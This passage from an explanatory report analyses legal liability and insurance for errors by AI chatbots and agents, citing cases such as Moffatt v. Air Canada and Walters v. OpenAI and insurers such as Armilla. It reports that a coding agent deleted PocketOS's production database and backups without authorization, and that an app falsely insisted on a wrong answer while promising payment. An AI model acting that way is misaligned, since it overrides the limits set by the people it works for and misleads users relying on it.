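Moffatt, who had no lawyer, took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss.

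The tribunal awarded the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. It calculated this as C$650.88 and added C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, for a total of C$812.02. The fares, charges and taxes it lists give a difference of C$670.88, so it seems to have made two addition errors of C$10 each, both in the airline's favour.

### The airline's defences

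Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by following the link. Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. Finally, the airline relied on its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, but didn't give the tribunal a copy of the relevant part. That defence failed for lack of evidence, so an airline that supplied the terms might do better with it.

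The Canadian lawyer Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Both descriptions seem fair. The ruling does not bind other courts, and the airline barely defended itself and did not explain how its chatbot worked. The conversation predated ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may not have used a language model.

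California has since ruled out a similar defence. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a 2025 state law, AB 316, that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. They can still present evidence about whether the harm was foreseeable, and a measured failure rate could be part of that evidence.

### Whether a low error rate would have helped

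Rivers asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. He did not ask how often it was right, and his decision mentions no error rate, tests or reviews of the chatbot's answers.

Suppose the airline had shown that 99.9% of 10,000 sampled answers were correct. That would have been some evidence of care, and it might have helped if the error had been a freak event. But if only one question in a thousand was about bereavement refunds, a chatbot could get all of those wrong and everything else right and still score 99.9%. The relevant figure was the error rate on bereavement refunds, which would have been 100% if the chatbot was reading from a fixed script. The airline could easily have measured that rate by testing the chatbot's answers against its written policy.

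The airline would have had a stronger case with records showing that staff compared the chatbot's answers with each policy page, repeated the comparison when a policy changed, and corrected errors soon after customers reported them. But measuring the chatbot's error rate could also have hurt the airline. If a test in October had revealed the bereavement error and nobody had fixed it, Moffatt could have used the test to show that the airline knew about the error.

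This kind of liability also covers only the people who claim. If 100 travellers had each lost C$650 through the same advice and five had won the same award as Moffatt, the airline would have paid about C$4,060 for C$65,000 of harm. Ignoring any insurance, that would add about C$41 per misled traveller to C, the cost of a wrong answer in the break-even formula, so the formula would still leave out most of the harm.

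### Weighing a precaution against the harm it prevents

"Reasonable care" sounds vague, but American judges have a formula for it. *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) concerned a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand proposed that the owner was careless if the burden of a precaution, B, was less than the probability of the harm, P, times the loss, L:

B < P × L

When a precaution only reduces the risk, P is how much it lowers the probability of harm. In one month, mistakes by the furniture shop's AI assistant caused 40 of 8,000 customers to miss a refund deadline and lose $400 each, or $16,000 in total. Suppose the shop can add two precautions, the cheaper one first.

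| Precaution | Monthly cost | Monthly loss prevented | Customers who still lose money | Careless to omit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy refund deadlines straight from the returns database | $3,000 | 30 × $400 = $12,000 | 10 | Yes |
| Also have staff approve every answer about refunds | $15,000 | 8 × $400 = $3,200 | 2 | No |

A shop that adopts the first precaution and omits the second has taken reasonable care by this test. The ten customers who still lose money, 0.125% of the total, would probably fail in a negligence claim. If the shop took neither precaution and 0.5% of customers lost money, it would probably be liable. The acceptable rate is whatever remains once the shop has taken every precaution that is worth its cost, so the test sets no fixed rate.

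That rate depends on the size of the business. A shop with 80 customers would spend the same $3,000 on the database connection to prevent, on average, $120 in losses. The test would therefore not require the connection, even though each customer faces the same risk. A vendor that serves thousands of small shops could spread the cost among them, so a court might reasonably expect more of the vendor.

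Hand's formula includes the customer's $400 in full, whereas the break-even formula includes only what the error costs the shop. A deployer that chose its threshold by profit alone could therefore be negligent even at a profitable failure rate.

Judges seldom do the calculation explicitly, and few deployers could give them a reliable estimate of P. But courts outside the United States weigh similar factors, as a German court did in May 2026.

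### The clinic whose chatbot invented specialists

The two managing directors of Aesthetify, a German company that offers beauty treatments, are doctors. In April 2025 the chatbot on the company's website answered three questions about their qualifications and said they held three different specialist titles. They held none of these, and two of the titles don't exist. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued and has published the judgment of the Higher Regional Court of Hamm.

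The clinic argued that it could not have foreseen the answers, because its contractor had trained the chatbot only on the clinic's accurate texts. The court treated the answers as the clinic's own commercial conduct, so it did not need to find that the clinic had been careless. It added that the clinic would also have lost under a duty of care. That duty depends on the danger of a violation and the importance of the interest at stake, weighed against the company's economic interest and the effort of prevention.

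People considering cosmetic surgery care a lot about a doctor's qualifications, so the clinic should have expected the question. The error was also easy to prevent. After the association complained, the clinic added an instruction to answer neutrally and a filter that blocked the German word for "specialist". The court concluded that the clinic could have added both before launch.

A 99% accuracy score would not have been a defense under this reasoning, because the error concerned an obvious and important question and was easy to fix. The filter presumably also stops the chatbot from mentioning the titles of the clinic's real specialists, a drawback the court did not discuss.

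The German court used the clinic's quick repair as evidence that prevention had been easy. American federal courts generally do not admit later repairs as proof of negligence, partly to avoid discouraging them. A deployer in Germany still has reason to make the repair, because each further culpable violation of the court's order could bring a fine of up to €250,000. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

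### When a failure rate makes a product defective

Product liability law judges the product a company sold, rather than the company's conduct, as negligence law does. American law recognises three kinds of defect. In a manufacturing defect, one item departs from its intended design, as a cracked bottle does. In a design defect, every item has the same problem. The third kind is a missing or inadequate warning.

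Many American courts judge designs by a risk-utility test. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk without costing too much or making the product much less useful. In the Tortus experiments on note-taking tools, for example, rewritten instructions more than halved the number of major errors. A vendor that kept selling the old version would struggle to defend it, because the alternative cost almost nothing, though the vendor could point out that the sample was small. Under this test, how the product compares with the best practical alternative matters more than the failure rate itself.

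An injured patient might prefer to argue that a hallucination is a manufacturing defect, because the vendor would then be liable however careful it had been, and any failure rate above zero would be too high. The vendor would answer that all its customers use the same model and that errors result from the model's design. The vendor seems to have the better argument, since Kalai and colleagues trace many errors to how models learn.

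Product liability would not have helped Moffatt, because in the United States it mostly covers physical injury and property damage rather than a lost discount. Claimants must also persuade the court that software is a product. DLA Piper reports that lawsuits against AI companies over mental-health harm rely mainly on product liability, so American courts will have to address these questions.

### Walters v. OpenAI and the effect of warnings

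The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI over a false statement that one journalist read and did not believe. The journalist, Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation, and ChatGPT wrongly reported that the suit accused Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl established within 90 minutes that this was false.

In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three independent grounds (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). The court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, that Walters had not shown OpenAI was at fault, and that he had not shown any recoverable loss. The first ground depended heavily on warnings. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, ChatGPT's terms warned users about inaccurate information,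 and the output contained further warnings and contradictions.

The second ground matters more for failure rates. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing a product it knew would make mistakes. The court replied that this reasoning would make OpenAI liable for any error "no matter the care it took" (quoted in Goldman, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). A company can therefore know that its residual failure rate is above zero and still not be negligent. Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently, and he offered none. He also did not rebut an OpenAI expert who called the company's efforts to avoid errors industry-leading.

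AEI (2025) welcomes the ruling because it gives developers a reason to warn users and work on reducing errors. Goldman is less comfortable with comparing OpenAI to industry practice. OpenAI is large enough to set that practice itself, he argues, and smaller companies may struggle to match it. He also considers the case too weak to draw many lessons from, since Walters admitted he had suffered no actual damages.

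Walters would have had a stronger case if an employer had believed the story and fired him. The warnings helped OpenAI because Riehl knew about ChatGPT's errors and checked the story. Moffatt had no such reason to doubt the chatbot's answer, and spent money relying on it. A notice like GOV.UK Chat's might help a deployer in Air Canada's position, but Rivers's remarks about double-checking suggest that a tribunal would not always accept it.

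A Chinese court also gave weight to warnings. An app had given a user the wrong address for a university campus, insisted it was right, and promised ¥100,000 if it was wrong. The user sued the developer for damages, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim. Liang's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* explains that the court did so because the app's promise did not bind the company and the service was not a product subject to strict liability. The user therefore had to prove fault. Song and Wang report that the developer met its duty of care by using accuracy measures common in the industry and reminding users that answers might be wrong. As in *Walters*, the court compared the company with its industry instead of requiring a particular error rate.

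### Why German courts gave less weight to users' ability to check

The Hamm court rejected the clinic's argument that people know chatbots make mistakes. It thought many consumers were especially inclined to trust a computer's answer, and remarked that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted such answers.

Sixteen days later LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ruled against Google over AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. When users searched for a publisher's name together with the German word for "scam", the overview answered "Yes" and associated the publisher with dubious companies. The publisher had no connection to them, and none of the pages the overview linked to claimed that it did. The court attributed the statements to Google and granted an interim injunction against most of them. Google said its overviews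 were designed to "reflect" information already on the web (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026).

Google argued that users could check the links and knew they should. The court replied that the overview read as a complete answer with no sign that it might be unreliable. It added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

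The two German claimants wanted the statements stopped, whereas Walters and the Hangzhou user wanted money. An injunction of the Munich kind doesn't require fault, so neither careful testing nor a low error rate is a defence. Google might be right in 9,999 of every 10,000 overviews and still have to stop making these claims. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, Vetrugno (2026) sees a common direction in these rulings and two from 2025, in which a Frankfurt court accepted such liability in principle and a Hamburg court applied it to a chatbot. That chatbot, Grok, had falsely claimed that an association received government funding (OECD, *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims*, 2026).

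An injunction gives a deployer a second threshold alongside the overall failure rate. The furniture shop may tolerate wrong answers in 1% of cases, but once a court has forbidden a particular false statement, the shop has to keep the rate of that statement as close to zero as it can. A filter can do this for a single word or name, but it would be much harder for a claim that the model can phrase in many ways.

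### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act imposes its main accuracy duties on high-risk systems. These include tools that rank job applicants or assess claims for public benefits (Annex III), and AI in some products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices (Annex I). An ordinary airline or furniture-shop chatbot is not high-risk, so the Act sets no accuracy duty for it, though its maker must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI.

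For high-risk systems, the Act places the duties on the "provider", the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. This is usually the vendor rather than the company that built the underlying model. Article 9 requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks and reduce them until it judges the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. The provider must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it set in advance. This goes further than the NHS matrix, whose likelihood levels contain no numbers, but the provider still chooses the thresholds.

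Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and it requires the instructions for use to include that level and the metrics used. Suppose a vendor declares that its recruitment tool agrees with experienced recruiters on 94% of applications. An employer can compare that figure with the tool's performance on the employer's own applicants, and with a rival tool's figure if both vendors used the same measure. The Act does not determine whether 94% is enough.

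None of this applies yet. The high-risk duties for Annex III were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, amended the Act to postpone them. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and August 2028 for Annex I.

The Act also gives injured people no claim for compensation. The Munich court noted that the Act only lets them complain to the authority that supervises the market. To seek damages, they have to rely on other laws, including the EU's new rules on defective products.

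### The revised Product Liability Directive

EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. By September, three had done so and twelve more had drafts, according to Baird (2026). The directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December. The EU corrected that date from the one in the original text, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* explains.

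The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product and imposes liability without fault. The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, although courts may presume some of this. According to Nohilly's *Transposition of Revised Product Liability Regime by 2026*, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts presume a defect if the vendor broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the injury, so the AI Act's accuracy duties could eventually help claimants indirectly.

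Suppose a vendor says that 99% of its tool's medical notes are free of serious errors, and a serious error in one note injures a patient. If the tool achieves only 96%, the patient has a good argument that it was less safe than people were entitled to expect. If it achieves 99%, the vendor can argue that the tool performed as described, but the patient can reply that nobody expects a medical tool to invent a drug allergy. The directive removes the question of fault, but a court would still have to decide how many errors make a product defective.

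The vendor's contracts would not protect it, because a manufacturer can't exclude this liability to the injured person. The maker of a defective component is also liable, and that could include the model provider, despite the disclaimers in its terms.

Covington (2025) notes that recoverable damage now includes psychological harm, but the directive still doesn't cover a purely financial loss like Moffatt's. The directive's preamble excludes information as such from the definition of a product, so a vendor might argue that a wrong answer is bad information from working software. That argument looks weak for a tool whose whole purpose is to produce correct notes. The *EU Product Liability Directive* (2024) confirms that people can still bring claims under national law based on contract or fault.

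Neither the AI Act nor the directive sets a permitted failure rate. National parliaments could not easily add one to their product-liability rules either, because the directive leaves them little room to deviate from it, according to Wolf Theiss' *Software, digital products and AI*.

### Whether the law should fix a number

The law sets numerical limits on failure rates for some products. In Britain, a company that sells packaged goods by weight must ensure that its packages contain at least the stated weight on average. No more than 2.5% may fall short by more than a set tolerance, and none by more than twice that tolerance. These rules allow some shortfalls because no filling machine is perfect, but set a stricter limit for larger ones.

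A similar rule for language model products would tell deployers what they have to achieve before they launch. It would also help claimants like Walters, who lost partly because he had no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done. A claimant could instead show that the product exceeded the legal limit. The limit would also come from outside the industry, which would answer Goldman's concern that courts judge OpenAI by a standard it sets itself.

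But an error rate is harder to inspect than the weight of a bag of flour, because two reviewers may disagree about whether an answer that omits a deadline is wrong. Companies could also meet a limit by refusing difficult questions or by choosing a denominator that lowers the reported rate. A single limit would be too strict for answers about sofas or too lax for answers about drug doses, so the law would need separate limits for many uses and would have to keep changing them as models improved. In OpenAI's tests with web browsing, o3's responses contained a major incorrect claim more than four times as often as those of gpt-5-thinking, which came out a few months later, so a limit designed around o3 would have been too lax to constrain the newer model.

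Some courts also worry about discouraging new products. The Hangzhou court warned that strict liability could hinder innovation, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations*. Dang (2026), in *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care*, reports that the president of China's supreme court has spoken of a "margin for error" in new technology. This is a good argument against a failure limit of zero, but a limit of 2% also allows a margin for error, and a company may find it easier to plan around than an unpredictable lawsuit.

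Numerical limits make most sense for narrow errors that are harmful and easy to recognise. A regulator could require that fewer than one clinical note in 1,000 contain an invented drug allergy. A vendor could support that claim, by the rule of three, by checking about 3,000 notes and finding no invented allergies. At three minutes a note, the check would take 150 hours, which is feasible for a company selling to hospitals. For a general assistant that answers questions about anything, regulating how companies measure and disclose their failure rates would be more practical, as the Texas settlement with Pieces does for advertised figures.

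Meeting a legal limit on failure rates should not be a complete defence. If it were, a furniture shop with a 1.9% failure rate and a 2% limit would have no legal reason to spend $3,000 on a connection to its returns database, even if that saved its customers $12,000 a month.

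## General insurers' exclusions and Armilla's cover for underperformance

A deployer that has to compensate a customer for a wrong answer may hope its insurance will pay. Most companies hold policies that could apply, but many of those policies don't mention AI, and some insurers are now adding exclusions for it. A few specialists sell policies that explicitly cover AI failures, including Armilla, a Toronto company whose policy covers losses when a product performs worse than expected. A change in the failure rate can therefore determine whether the deployer or the insurer bears the loss.

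### Policies that don't mention AI

If a policy neither names nor excludes AI failures, any cover it gives for them is silent, and a claim depends on wording that the insurer drafted for other kinds of loss. Four kinds of policy matter most:

- General liability insurance pays claims by other people for bodily injury, damage to their property, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation.
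- Cyber insurance pays for hacks and data breaches, including the company's own costs.
- Technology errors and omissions (E&O) insurance pays when customers sue because a technology product or service failed them.
- Directors and officers (D&O) insurance pays claims over how managers ran the company.

Suppose the furniture shop's assistant invents a returns deadline and a customer sues for the $400 she lost. Cyber insurance probably won't pay, because it usually requires a security incident or a data breach, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. General liability insurance won't cover a purely financial loss. Errors and omissions (E&O) insurance fits best, but a furniture shop may not have it, and insurers didn't write these policies with a model's occasional errors in mind.

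Coverage can also depend on how the claimant's lawyer describes the failure. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* points out that one AI system can lead to claims under several policies. If a recruitment tool wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant may sue the employer for discrimination, and the employer may sue the vendor over defective software.

Most insurers have not taken a public position. *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the research organisation RAND spent much of 2026 reading the policy forms that insurers file with US state regulators. RAND sorted insurers into those that exclude AI, those that expressly cover it and those that do neither. The last group was the largest, although RAND identified it by elimination. RAND concluded that when a policy neither excludes nor expressly covers AI, cover remains possible but a dispute is more likely.

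Even firms that study these losses avoid saying which policy covers them. The analytics company CyberCube drew up a grid of six kinds of AI event and eleven kinds of policy, but left every square blank for insurers to fill in (Hinton, 2026, *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*). The insurer AXA XL listed four AI loss scenarios, including a defective output that harms a third party, without matching them to policies (Hinton, 2026, *One AI Failure, Four Policies*).

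The American law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that several existing kinds of liability insurance already cover AI liability, and that fears about insurability are exaggerated or unwarranted. They may well be right about injuries and defamation, which general liability insurance has long covered whatever the cause. Their argument is less reassuring for the furniture shop, because its assistant mostly causes financial losses.

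### The three general liability exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording for American insurers. In January 2026 it released three optional exclusions for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Carrier Management published Verisk's descriptions of the cover these exclusions remove.

| Form | Policy it changes | Cover it removes | A claim the insurer could then refuse |
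|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | The shop's assistant tells a customer not to anchor a bookcase, and it falls on a child |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only | The assistant falsely tells a customer that a rival sells stolen furniture |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage | A model writes the assembly instructions for a bed, which collapses |

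An insurer that adds CG 40 48 instead of CG 40 47 would still cover the falling bookcase.

The three forms don't affect the customer who misses a refund deadline or Jake Moffatt, who lost an airfare discount, because general liability insurance would not have paid either of them anyway. The forms also leave cyber, E&O and D&O policies unchanged. They matter most to deployers whose products could injure someone or damage a reputation, and have little effect on coverage for the most common kind of chatbot error.

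Nobody seems to know how many insurers use the three exclusions. ISO's standard forms appear in more than 80% of American property and casualty policies, but that figure covers all its forms, and RAND had no data on these. In a July 2026 article that Carrier Management republished, Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the exclusions, said he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, had seen more insurers file to use them and expected insurers to quickly adopt AI exclusions of some kind. She thought competition might hold some insurers back, since a broad exclusion makes a policy harder to sell.

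A filing only gives an insurer permission to use an exclusion. Ropes & Gray notes that several insurers have said publicly that they do not currently plan to use the exclusions they filed, although they could introduce them at a later renewal with little warning. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), the insurance specialist Erin Kenneally argues that insurers are removing AI cover from policies faster than they are adding it. She may be right, but her claim is hard to check without adoption figures, and her company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk.

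### Broader exclusions

In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley introduced what it calls an "absolute" AI exclusion for D&O, E&O and fiduciary policies. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* quotes the wording, which excludes claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" any actual or alleged use of AI. The exclusion also applies to claims over a company's statements about AI. Berkley defines AI as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations, which, read literally, could include a spam filter.

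This is a bigger problem for most deployers than the ISO forms, because E&O insurance is the ordinary policy most likely to pay for a wrong answer. Another insurer, Hamilton, has used a narrower exclusion that applies only to generative AI, but that still includes language model products.

Policyholder Pulse, a legal blog for companies that buy insurance, argues that courts should limit these exclusions, although it considers the outcome uncertain. American courts read exclusions narrowly and against the insurer. If any part of a lawsuit might be covered, the insurer generally has to defend all of it. For example, a customer might sue the furniture shop because its assistant misstated the deadline and because an employee then ignored her complaint. The second allegation doesn't involve AI, so the insurer might have to defend the shop against both. Courts may also refuse to apply an exclusion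 so broad that it removes most of the cover the company paid for. This argument becomes stronger as more of a company's work involves AI.

These arguments are reasonable, but they help only policyholders willing to fight their insurers. For a claim of $400, or even $40,000, the legal costs could easily exceed the payout. As of July 2026, McMullin knew of no leading case on how courts would interpret the exclusions.

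Some insurers can also remove most of a company's cover without an exclusion, by setting a sublimit that caps the payment for one kind of loss below the policy's overall limit. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) gives the example of a $5 million cyber programme that pays at most $500,000 for an AI claim. A broker at Lockton described a lower sublimit of $25,000 in a $5 million general policy. On a $1 million loss, the first policy would pay half and the second 2.5%. Lockton sells Armilla's insurance, so its broker had a reason to choose an unfavourable example.

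### Which policy might have paid for PocketOS

PocketOS sells reservation and payment software to car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database PocketOS's customers relied on and the backups stored with it. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the agent did this in nine seconds with one command to Railway, the company that hosted the data (post reproduced in AI Incident Database, 2026). The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. The most recent surviving copy was three months old, but Railway later helped recover the data.

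OpenAI's severity scale for its own agents puts deleting cloud data without asking at level 3 out of 4. An insurer would find it harder to decide what kind of event the PocketOS deletion was, because nobody had broken in. The agent used an access token that PocketOS had given too many permissions.

A general liability policy would probably have paid nothing, even without an AI exclusion. It covers other people's losses, and the standard American form does not treat electronic data as property that someone can damage.

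A cyber policy is the natural place to claim the cost of restoring the data and PocketOS's own lost income. Salangsang argues that these policies are generally written for intrusions, so they may not cover a deletion by an agent with valid credentials. PocketOS could answer that it never authorised the deletion, even if it had authorised the agent. It would have a much better chance under a policy that also covers accidental system failures, as some do.

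If a rental company had sued PocketOS over lost bookings, technology E&O insurance would have fitted the claim well, because PocketOS had sold a service that stopped working. An exclusion like Berkley's could have removed that cover. E&O insurance also generally pays for claims by customers, so PocketOS would still have had to bear its own recovery costs.

PocketOS does not appear to have published its insurance arrangements or any claim. Cyber insurance has become slightly more favourable to companies in its position. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that insurers are mostly clarifying how existing wording applies to AI instead of excluding AI. But it also reports that some are discussing exclusions for an agent that acts as designed and makes a costly decision, which some insurers may not regard as a cyber event.

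### What Armilla insures

Armilla launched its liability policy on 30 April 2025. Armilla is a coverholder at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, so it can write policies on behalf of insurers there, and those insurers carry the risk. Chaucer was the first insurer to lead the policy and offered it to companies in the United States for claims anywhere in the world.

Both developers and deployers can buy the cover. If a customer or another third party sues over harm from an underperforming AI tool, the insurers pay the damages and legal fees. The policy doesn't cover the deployer's own losses, such as lost sales.

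Armilla assesses the model before it offers cover. In *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a Financial Times article reprinted by Armilla, its chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, said the company estimates how likely the model's performance is to degrade, then compensates the customer if it does. Chaucer said it would turn down systems it considered too prone to breakdown.

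According to the same article, the policy applies only if the insurer judges that the AI performed below initial expectations, so a mistake on its own does not trigger it. Armilla gave the example of a chatbot that provides correct information 95% of the time at first and later only 85%.

The article attributes the risk partly to models that "learn" over time. Most deployed language models don't learn from each conversation, but their accuracy can still fall. Slides from a Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) seminar distinguish two causes. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as when the furniture shop starts selling garden sheds and customers ask about planning permission. In concept drift, the correct answer changes, as when the shop shortens its returns period and the assistant keeps giving the old one. A model provider's update can also lower accuracy, even if nothing at the shop has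 changed.

### A year of 100,000 answers

In this hypothetical example, a company's assistant gives 100,000 answers a year, and Armilla has assessed it as 95% accurate. One wrong answer in 100 costs a customer $400, and every such customer makes a claim. The table compares a normal year with one in which accuracy is 85% throughout. It leaves out legal costs and any deductible, which is the part of a loss that the policyholder pays.

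| | 95% accurate | 85% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Customers' claims | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Insurers pay, if they cover only the additional harm | $0 | $40,000 |
| Insurers pay, if they cover every claim once accuracy has fallen | $0 | $60,000 |
| Insurers pay, if they cover any harmful error | $20,000 | $60,000 |

Armilla's public descriptions do not make clear which of the last three rows is right. In the Financial Times account, the cover requires a fall in performance, which rules out the last row. But in its launch statement, Armilla (2025) described a "broadly affirmative trigger" that includes a failure to perform as intended, critical errors, hallucinations and inaccuracies that lead to damages. An assistant that invents a returns deadline is not performing as intended, so a single harmful error might meet that description.

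Armilla does not appear to have published the policy itself. The Financial Times account is the more specific of the two, and Ramakrishnan's own explanation supports it. A deployer should therefore assume that harm from the expected 5% is uninsured unless its contract clearly covers it.

Insurers have a sensible commercial reason for leaving those errors out. If they expected to pay $20,000 every year, they would have to charge at least that much plus their own costs, and the company would save money by paying the customers directly. Insurance is more useful for losses that are large and unpredictable.

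But an ordinary error can also cause a large loss. Suppose accuracy is 95% in nine years out of ten and 85% in the tenth. The assistant gives 60,000 wrong answers over the decade, 15,000 of them in the bad year. If each wrong answer is equally likely to cause a $2 million lawsuit, the lawsuit has a three-in-four chance of coming from a year in which the assistant performed as expected, in which case a policy that required a fall in accuracy would pay nothing.

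The trigger works even less well for an agent like the one at PocketOS. If an agent completes 99,999 of 100,000 tasks correctly and deletes the company's database in the other one, the deletion barely lowers its success rate. To cover that loss, the contract would have to count a single unauthorised deletion as underperformance, regardless of the agent's overall success rate.

### How to measure the fall

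Armilla has not said publicly how it measures the original 95%, how large a fall has to be to be covered, or over what period the fall is measured. The period can change the size of the fall. If the assistant is 95% accurate until the end of September and 85% accurate for the last three months, its average for the year is 92.5%. The fall is then ten percentage points when measured between quarters, but 2.5 when measured between years.

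A benchmark for overall accuracy can miss a serious failure in one topic. Suppose 5% of questions concern refunds, and a faulty returns page reduces the accuracy of those answers from 95% to 20%. Overall accuracy falls by only 3.75 points, to 91.25%, even though nearly all the customers who lose money asked about refunds. A separate benchmark for refunds in the contract would protect the company better.

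A fall in accuracy from 95% to 85% is easy to detect. If reviewers find 85 correct answers in a random sample of 100, the true accuracy is probably between 77% and 91%, which is clearly below 95%. A fall from 95% to 93% is harder to detect, and a reasonable chance of detecting it requires a sample of about 1,000. In both cases, the reviewers have to use the same definition of a correct answer as in the original assessment. Since the insurer decides whether performance fell short, the deployer should keep its logs and the original test so that it can challenge the decision.

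The benchmark also means that the policy covers only a decline from the assistant's initial accuracy. If an assistant was 80% accurate when the policy began and remains so, it has not underperformed, although a fifth of its answers are wrong. One that falls from 99% to 97% has tripled its errors and might qualify for a payout, although it is still far more accurate than the first. The insurers can refuse to cover the first assistant, but if they accept it, the deployer still bears the losses from the failure rate it accepted at the start.

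### Armilla's comment on Air Canada

Armilla told the Financial Times that its policy would have covered Air Canada's loss from honouring a discount the airline's chatbot had invented, if the chatbot "was found to have performed worse than expected". The claim might well have failed on that condition. If the chatbot had misstated the refund rule since its launch, its performance had not declined, and Air Canada would have had to argue that it expected correct answers about bereavement fares and that the initial assessment had missed the problem.

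Moffatt's small award was probably far below the deductible on a large company's liability policy. Armilla's insurance would be more useful if thousands of passengers had received the same wrong answer and joined one lawsuit. That is also when the insurers would look most closely at whether the error was there from the beginning.

### The 2026 package with Chaucer

In February 2026 Armilla and Chaucer launched Vanguard AI, which combines Chaucer's cyber and technology E&O insurance with Armilla's AI liability policy. Chaucer's part covers hacks, outages and technology service failures (Armilla, 2026). Armilla's part covers wrong outputs, underperformance and the actions of AI agents when no cyber event has occurred, and it can apply even if nobody was negligent. If an incident involves both parts, the two companies divide the claim according to the harm, under rules agreed in advance.

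The AI policy has a limit of at least $25 million per organisation across all claims, and the cyber insurance has a separate limit of $10 million, according to Chaucer. A large AI claim therefore doesn't use up the money available for a hack. The AI policy would also cover the $2 million lawsuit for which a model provider would pay at most $200,000 under its contract, if the claim met the policy's trigger.

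The package would have suited PocketOS better than a cyber policy alone. A rental company's claim over the agent's actions would probably fall under Armilla's part, and Chaucer's part might cover the outage. PocketOS would not have needed to prove an intrusion to claim under one of the parts. But the companies have not published the allocation rules, so it isn't clear how they would divide a loss in which an agent's mistake caused the outage.

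### Munich Re's guaranteed levels

Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured AI performance since 2018 and now sells this cover as aiSure. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three forms of the cover, which differ in who receives the payout.

- Contractual liabilities: a vendor guarantees its product's performance to a customer. If the product misses the guaranteed level, the customer gets compensation and Munich Re bears the cost.
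- Own damages: a deployer insures itself against financial losses from an AI system it uses, whether it built or bought the system.
- General liability: a vendor or deployer insures itself against lawsuits, for example over discrimination.

Unlike model providers' standard contracts, the first form pays the buyer when a product misses a performance figure. Munich Re does not require legal liability, so a customer can get paid without proving in court that the vendor was careless. Armilla sells vendors a similar product, separate from its liability policy. Its *AI Insurance Tailored to Your Needs* describes a warranty that pays when a product misses the accuracy or other targets in a customer's contract.

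The parties start from the model's record when they set the level. Munich Re examines how the vendor built the model and uses past performance to estimate how often the model will miss a given target. More stable models have lower premiums. The insurer Mosaic, which sells aiSure cover of up to €15 million, writes the threshold into each policy. Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, Dennis Bertram, gave three examples in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*: a property valuation within 10% of the sale price, detection of 95% of manufacturing defects, and detection of at least 98% of fraudulent transactions.

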